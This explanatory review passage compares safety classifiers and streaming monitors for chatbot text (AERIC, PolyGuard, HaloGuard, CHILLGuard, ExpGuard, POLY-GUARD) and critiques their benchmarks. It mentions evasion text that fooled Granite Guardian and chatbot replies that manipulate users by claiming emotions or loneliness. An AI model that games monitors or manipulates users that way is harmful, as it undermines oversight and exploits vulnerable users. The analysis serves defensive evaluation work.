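A classifier with a longer input limit can read the whole conversation at once. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 classifiers on material including dialogues in which the user's intent emerges gradually. It is a different project from the multilingual PolyGuard. It compared these dialogues with single statements and requests in two subjects, code generation and cybersecurity. After five classifiers with F1 scores below 10 were excluded, 12 of the remaining 14 did better on conversations about code and 13 did better on conversations about cybersecurity, with an average gain of more than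 5 percent.

Kang and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra context. But language models generated these conversations, and the harm may be more explicit in a dialogue that includes the chatbot's answers than in a single request. The classifiers evidently benefit from some context, but this test doesn't show whether they would detect a plan that develops over a hundred messages.

### Patterns of flags

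A service can also classify each reply separately and look for patterns in the flags. Akpinar and colleagues tried this with their eight psychological risk factors, such as a chatbot's claims to have emotions. Their best detector is a cascade in which a simple linear model screens every reply and a language model then checks only those that look suspicious. It flags a behavior only if both models detect it. On the team's human-labeled test set, it averaged 86 percent precision and 76 percent recall.

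The team ran the cascade on 6,237 replies from 705 conversations in DelusionEval, a collection of personal chats that show behavior linked to delusions. When a reply was flagged for one behavior, the next reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as an average reply to be flagged for the same behavior. Flags for different behaviors also tended to occur in the same reply.

This doesn't necessarily mean that one such reply leads to another. Suppose a tenth of conversations involve a chatbot playing a human character, half of the replies in those conversations are flagged at random, and no replies in other conversations are flagged. The overall flag rate is then 5 percent, but the rate after a flagged reply is 50 percent, ten times the overall rate, although no reply influences the next. Some behaviors also overlap by definition. A chatbot that asks a user to stay because it would be lonely is both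 reinforcing attachment and claiming an emotion.

The clustering is still useful for monitoring because a company can focus on a small group of conversations. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would have to follow the users to find out whether those conversations harm people.

### Scoring a reply while the chatbot writes it

Most guard models classify text only once it is complete, and the user of a streaming chatbot may have read it by then. Qwen3Guard has a separate streaming version with an added component that classifies each token as the chatbot generates it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes this version as modestly less accurate than the one that classifies complete text.

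*AERIC* (2026) describes a cheaper method that doesn't need a second language model. To write each token, a chatbot's model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, that represents the conversation so far. AERIC takes these numbers, which the model has to compute anyway, and calculates three scores from them:

- **Hazard:** whether harmful text is likely to begin soon. The training examples mark where the harmful part of a reply starts, so AERIC can learn what the hidden states look like shortly before it.
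- **Support:** whether the reply still looks safe, supportive or calming.
- **Drift:** whether the reply is moving in an unsafe direction for this prompt. AERIC learns this from pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt.

It combines them for each token, with α and β as fixed weights:

score = hazard − α × support + β × drift

A single odd token shouldn't stop a reply, so AERIC smooths the scores. Each smoothed value is 30 percent of the latest score plus 70 percent of the previous smoothed value. If the score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed value rises to 0.30, 0.51 and 0.66 over the next three tokens. AERIC flags the reply once this value reaches a threshold.

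The table compares AERIC with three guard models when Qwen3-8B is the chatbot. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random unsafe item above a random safe one, so guessing gets 0.5. DiaSafety contains dialogues whose safety depends on context, and Harmful Advice contains advice that can sound reasonable. The next two columns show how often each monitor flagged replies to harmful HarmBench requests within their first 8 or 64 tokens. WildGuard and ShieldGemma don't have streaming versions, so the team reran them every eight tokens for the last three columns.

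| Monitor | AUROC, DiaSafety | AUROC, Harmful Advice | Flagged by token 8 | Flagged by token 64 | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AERIC | 0.714 | 0.858 | 57.5% | 64.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4B | 0.683 | 0.822 | 4.7% | 10.6% | 79.4% |
| WildGuard | 0.686 | 0.678 | 13.1% | 14.4% | 216.7% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 0.490 | 0.371 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 158.7% |

AERIC's clearest advantage is its speed. A HarmBench reply of up to 64 tokens took 1.21 seconds without monitoring, 1.24 with AERIC and 2.15 with Qwen3Guard-Stream. But AERIC requires access to the chatbot's hidden states, which most developers who rent a model through an online service don't have.

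AERIC's AUROC is only slightly higher than Qwen3Guard-Stream's, and it is calculated from the score at the end of each reply, so it doesn't measure early warning. On Harmful Advice, adding the support score to the hazard score raised AUROC from 0.687 to 0.843.

The early flags are hard to interpret because HarmBench labels the requests, not the replies. If Qwen3-8B refuses a request, the reply is safe and a flag is a false alarm, yet this test counts the flag as a success. AERIC raised nearly nine-tenths of its flags within the first eight tokens, before a reply could contain much, so it may mainly be recognizing harmful requests. The other monitors used their standard settings, but AERIC's threshold allowed up to 10 percent false alarms on separate calibration data, enough to make a service very frustrating to use if each one interrupted a reply.

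### Seventeen languages

Several guard models learned mainly from English examples. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a family of multilingual models on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. They translated about three quarters of these from WildGuardMix and took the rest from live conversations. For the test set, they used GPT-4o to translate WildGuardTest into the other 16 languages and kept the labels of the English originals.

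On harmful prompts in this test, the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard had an F1 of 87.1, compared with 68.0 for Llama Guard 3. PolyGuard's training and test data have the same origin, so results on other datasets are more informative. The table gives F1 scores on English and multilingual versions of three other datasets.

| Classifier | OpenAI's set, English | OpenAI's set, multilingual | XSafety, English | XSafety, multilingual | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, multilingual |
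|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, 7B | 74.4 | 69.5 | 72.1 | 35.3 | 93.9 | 86.4 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 78.7 | 74.0 | 60.8 | 25.7 | 79.9 | 78.1 |
| MD-Judge | 79.9 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 17.2 | 91.2 | 38.5 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 74.4 | 68.1 | 58.0 | 22.5 | 82.6 | 66.9 |

MD-Judge was nearly as good as PolyGuard on the English version of MultiJail but less than half as good on the multilingual version, so an English score can be a very poor guide to performance in other languages. Llama Guard 3 lost less than two points on the same dataset. On XSafety, ten of the eleven classifiers, including PolyGuard, lost more than 20 points. Kumar and colleagues suggest that XSafety's short prompts are difficult for a model trained on longer ones.

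To check the translations, Kumar and colleagues had three people judge each of 50 items per language. The annotators rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average. They agreed only moderately on whether a text was harmful (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46). The majority labels for the English text and its translation almost always matched (alpha of 0.94), but the same people judged both versions, which makes a match more likely.

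Translated tests also leave out much of what makes moderation in another language difficult. Their requests were first written in English, so they lack the local slang, political references and insults that a Thai or Polish user might write.

### HaloGuard's false alarms in Hindi and Thai

HaloGuard's developers translated their training data into 46 languages. In an early version, they translated only the harmful prompts, so the classifier learned to associate other scripts with harm. It flagged the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. They then translated each harmful prompt together with its harmless counterpart, so that the language would not predict the label.

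The table shows the results in percent.

| Language group | 0.8B, false-positive rate | 0.8B, miss rate | 0.8B, F1 | 4B, false-positive rate | 4B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1 | 0.3 | 87.1 | 16.1 | 90.3 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5 | 1.4 | 86.4 | 17.6 | 88.6 |
| Arabic-script | 22.9 | 2.0 | 85.9 | 17.8 | 88.2 |
| European and Semitic | 16.2 | 1.0 | 89.8 | 12.7 | 91.6 |
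| Indic | 68.5 | 5.8 | 66.2 | 60.7 | 67.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7 | 8.7 | 66.6 | 52.6 | 68.4 |

The smaller model flagged about two thirds of acceptable prompts in the Indic and Southeast Asian groups, which would make a chatbot nearly unusable. The larger model did only slightly better.

These groups probably cover fewer languages than their names suggest. The reported averages across all languages match the table only if the test is PolyGuard's and every language is weighted equally. In that test, Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai is the only Southeast Asian one. The results therefore don't directly measure performance on Bengali, Tamil or Vietnamese, or on any of the seven African languages in HaloGuard's training data.

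*HaloGuard 1.0* concludes that every other language group has a higher false-positive rate than English, but the English rate it uses, 4.3 percent, comes from a different set of benchmarks. On this test, the English rate is 22.1 percent, and the European and Semitic group does better than English. The English prompts come from WildGuardTest, but the same model's F1 is 87.1 on this test and 95.9 on WildGuardTest. A different threshold or PolyGuard's new labels could explain that gap.

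The developers attribute the poor results for the Indic and Southeast Asian groups to limited training data. Harmful prompts make up 28.7 percent of the Indic examples and 30.1 percent of the Southeast Asian ones, compared with 45.4 percent in English. But the European and Semitic group, which has the best results, has an even lower share, at 26.7 percent. A shortage of harmful examples would also be more likely to cause misses than false alarms.

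Their other explanations are more plausible. They held back more of the data in languages where they considered coverage thin, and translation models refused to translate some harmful prompts. Poor translations may also have contributed. The developers used a second model to check that each harmful prompt kept its meaning, but in an Amharic trial that model rejected 29 of 30 translations that had passed other accuracy checks. They turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so translation errors in those languages are more likely to remain in the training data.

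Users also mix languages within a message, as in Hinglish, a blend of Hindi and English. HaloGuard's translated examples are each in one language, and its developers acknowledge that these examples only partly cover mixed-language messages.

### Chinese text and Chinese rules

In *CHILLGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for Chinese with a taxonomy based on Chinese regulations. Its 31 categories fall into five groups, including "Violations of Core Socialist Values" and infringement of people's rights. To make prompts harder to recognize, the team rewrote them with homophones, cultural allusions and irony. Four language models then voted on whether each prompt was safe, and a fifth broke ties.

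On the team's own test of 51,745 prompts, the 8-billion-parameter CHILLGuard had an F1 of 89.8, compared with 77.4 for Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode, 52.4 for the same model in loose mode, and 50.7 for WildGuard. Much of this gap seems to come from the test's rules rather than its language. WildGuard scored 77.0 on infringements of people's rights but only 31.2 on violations of core socialist values, and it would have done badly on both if it couldn't understand Chinese.

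CHILLGuard also scored 77.4 on ChineseSafe, a test from another team, compared with 68.1 for PolyGuard. PolyGuard did better on the Chinese versions of its own test and WildGuardTest. On replies, CHILLGuard averaged 79.2 across three datasets, below Llama Guard 3's 83.3, although Yu and colleagues describe their classifier as consistently better.

### Finance, medicine and law

A classifier may treat a request for ways to "obscure high haircuts" as a question about hairdressing. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in the value a lender assigns to an asset, to allow for risk, so the request is for help misleading people about risk. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts based on them. They used the results to train a classifier, also called ExpGuard, and build a test of 2,275 items.

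Kang and colleagues built a benchmark from more than 150 official policies, such as guidance from financial regulators and bar associations. They used language models with few safety restrictions to write texts that broke specific rules, then created a safe counterpart for each text. The benchmark covers eight areas, including finance and law but not medicine. The table gives F1 scores from both projects.

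| Classifier | ExpGuard's prompts, finance | ExpGuard's prompts, medicine | ExpGuard's prompts, law | POLY-GUARD, finance | POLY-GUARD, law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 94.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 | – | – |
| Granite Guardian, 3B | – | – | – | 90.4 | 80.2 |
| WildGuard | 84.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 | 86.5 | 76.4 |
| Aegis, stricter version | 84.8 | 77.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 | 52.1 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 49.6 | 44.2 |
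| ShieldGemma, 9B | 2.4 | 38.5 | 11.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Microsoft's filter | 6.0 | 21.7 | 18.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 16.6 | 8.9 |

WildGuard does reasonably well on both tests without special training in these subjects. Microsoft's and OpenAI's filters score near zero mostly because their policies concentrate on other categories, such as hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A polite request for help with insider trading may be outside their scope, so a bank that relied on either filter would need another safeguard.

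When Choi and colleagues trained ExpGuard without the specialist data, its overall F1 on prompts fell from 93.3 to 85.3, about the same as WildGuard's 84.4. On replies it fell only from 92.7 to 92.0, still far above WildGuard's 77.4. The specialist data therefore explains most of ExpGuard's lead on prompts but very little of its lead on replies. The same two language models wrote the compliant answers and the refusals in ExpGuard's data, so the classifier may have learned to recognize their styles.

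Experts also checked fewer of the labels than the paper's summary suggests. Authors who have worked in banking reviewed the finance labels, but no doctors or lawyers checked the others. The bankers' labels agreed closely with those of three language models (kappa was 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for replies), partly because the bankers were reviewing the models' labels. One prompt labeled harmful is about arbitrage betting, which means placing bets with several bookmakers to guarantee a profit. According to the accompanying explanation, this "isn't always illegal", so a company could reasonably allow the question.

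Kang and colleagues found that the classifiers missed more than they wrongly flagged. On social media topics, average precision was 70 percent and average recall 48 percent. They also conclude that smaller classifiers can outperform larger ones. They base this partly on Llama Guard 3, whose 1-billion-parameter version had a higher average F1 (48.5) than its 8-billion-parameter version (42.3). But the smaller model's F1 was between 46 and 52 in every area, about what coin tosses would score on a test that is half unsafe, so its higher average isn't evidence that it can tell safe content from unsafe.

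Classifiers that score well on ordinary requests may also fail when users try to evade them. Kang and colleagues took finance examples that five classifiers had correctly flagged and added text designed to mislead a classifier. WildGuard and the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian had almost the same F1 on the original finance test, but WildGuard accepted 3.6 percent of the altered examples and Granite Guardian accepted 84.2 percent.

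### Flags without gold labels

Akpinar and colleagues tested their detectors for psychological risk factors on real conversations that nobody had labeled for these behaviors. They drew random English conversations from WildChat, with 10,066 chatbot replies in total. The table shows the share of replies with at least one flag, along with the results for DelusionEval.

| Detector | WildChat | DelusionEval |
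|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 3.2% | 37.8% |
| Small neural network | 3.8% | 32.7% |
| Language model as judge | 0.4% | 21.5% |
| Cascade | 1.5% | 14.9% |

One of the WildChat figures is probably wrong. The cascade flags a reply only if the judge also flags it, so it shouldn't flag more replies than the judge does alone. Random variation between runs of the judge is unlikely to explain a rate almost four times as high. The team also reports that the cascade flagged no single behavior in more than 0.2 percent of replies, so a total of 1.5 percent would require nearly all eight behaviors to be flagged at close to that rate and almost never in the same reply.

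Even a correct flag rate wouldn't show how common the behaviors are. If b is the share of replies that contain one, then:

flag rate = recall × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b)

Suppose the flag rate is 1.5 percent and recall is 76 percent, as on the team's test set. The true rate of violations, b, is then 2 percent if there are no false alarms, 0.7 percent if the false-positive rate is 1 percent, and zero if it is 1.5 percent. Recall may be lower on live traffic. If it were 30 percent, with no false alarms, b would be 5 percent.

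A flag rate helps a company plan for how many replies would need a second check. On WildChat, the linear model passed on so few cases that the cascade needed 97 percent fewer language-model judgments than checking every reply for every behavior. Flag rates can also reveal large differences between groups of conversations. All four detectors flagged far more replies in DelusionEval than in WildChat, and false alarms alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

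To estimate precision, the team read 100 flagged cases from conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, that 1,038 Reddit users had excerpted and posted. Averaged over six behaviors, the estimated precision was 76 percent for the cascade and 38 percent for the linear model, with wide margins of error. Users chose which excerpts to post, so these figures may not apply to ordinary Replika conversations.

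The Replika excerpts also exposed a gap in the training data, which excluded requests for role-play. The language model flagged 26.7 percent of replies for claiming a physical body. Over three quarters of those replies contained actions between asterisks, as is usual in role-play chats. When a chatbot writes that it takes the user's hand, it could be making a claim about itself or describing a character, and it may not be clear from the reply alone which it is doing.

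Estimating recall also requires reading replies that the detector did not flag, and many of them when the behavior is rare. If reviewers read 300 random unflagged replies from WildChat and found nothing, the true rate among unflagged replies could still be about 1 percent. At that rate, the detector would have missed about 100 cases in the full sample, compared with about 150 flagged replies if the cascade's 1.5 percent is correct.

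Akpinar and colleagues recommend testing detectors on synthetic and public data so that staff don't routinely have to read customers' private chats. But the cascade's precision was 97 percent on a small public sample from DelusionEval and 76 percent on the Replika excerpts, so a company can't assume that a figure from public data applies to its own service. The team also warns against using flags to judge individual users or conversations. At the precision estimated for Replika, about a quarter of the flags would be wrong, so a company that stepped in after every flag would interrupt many conversations needlessly.
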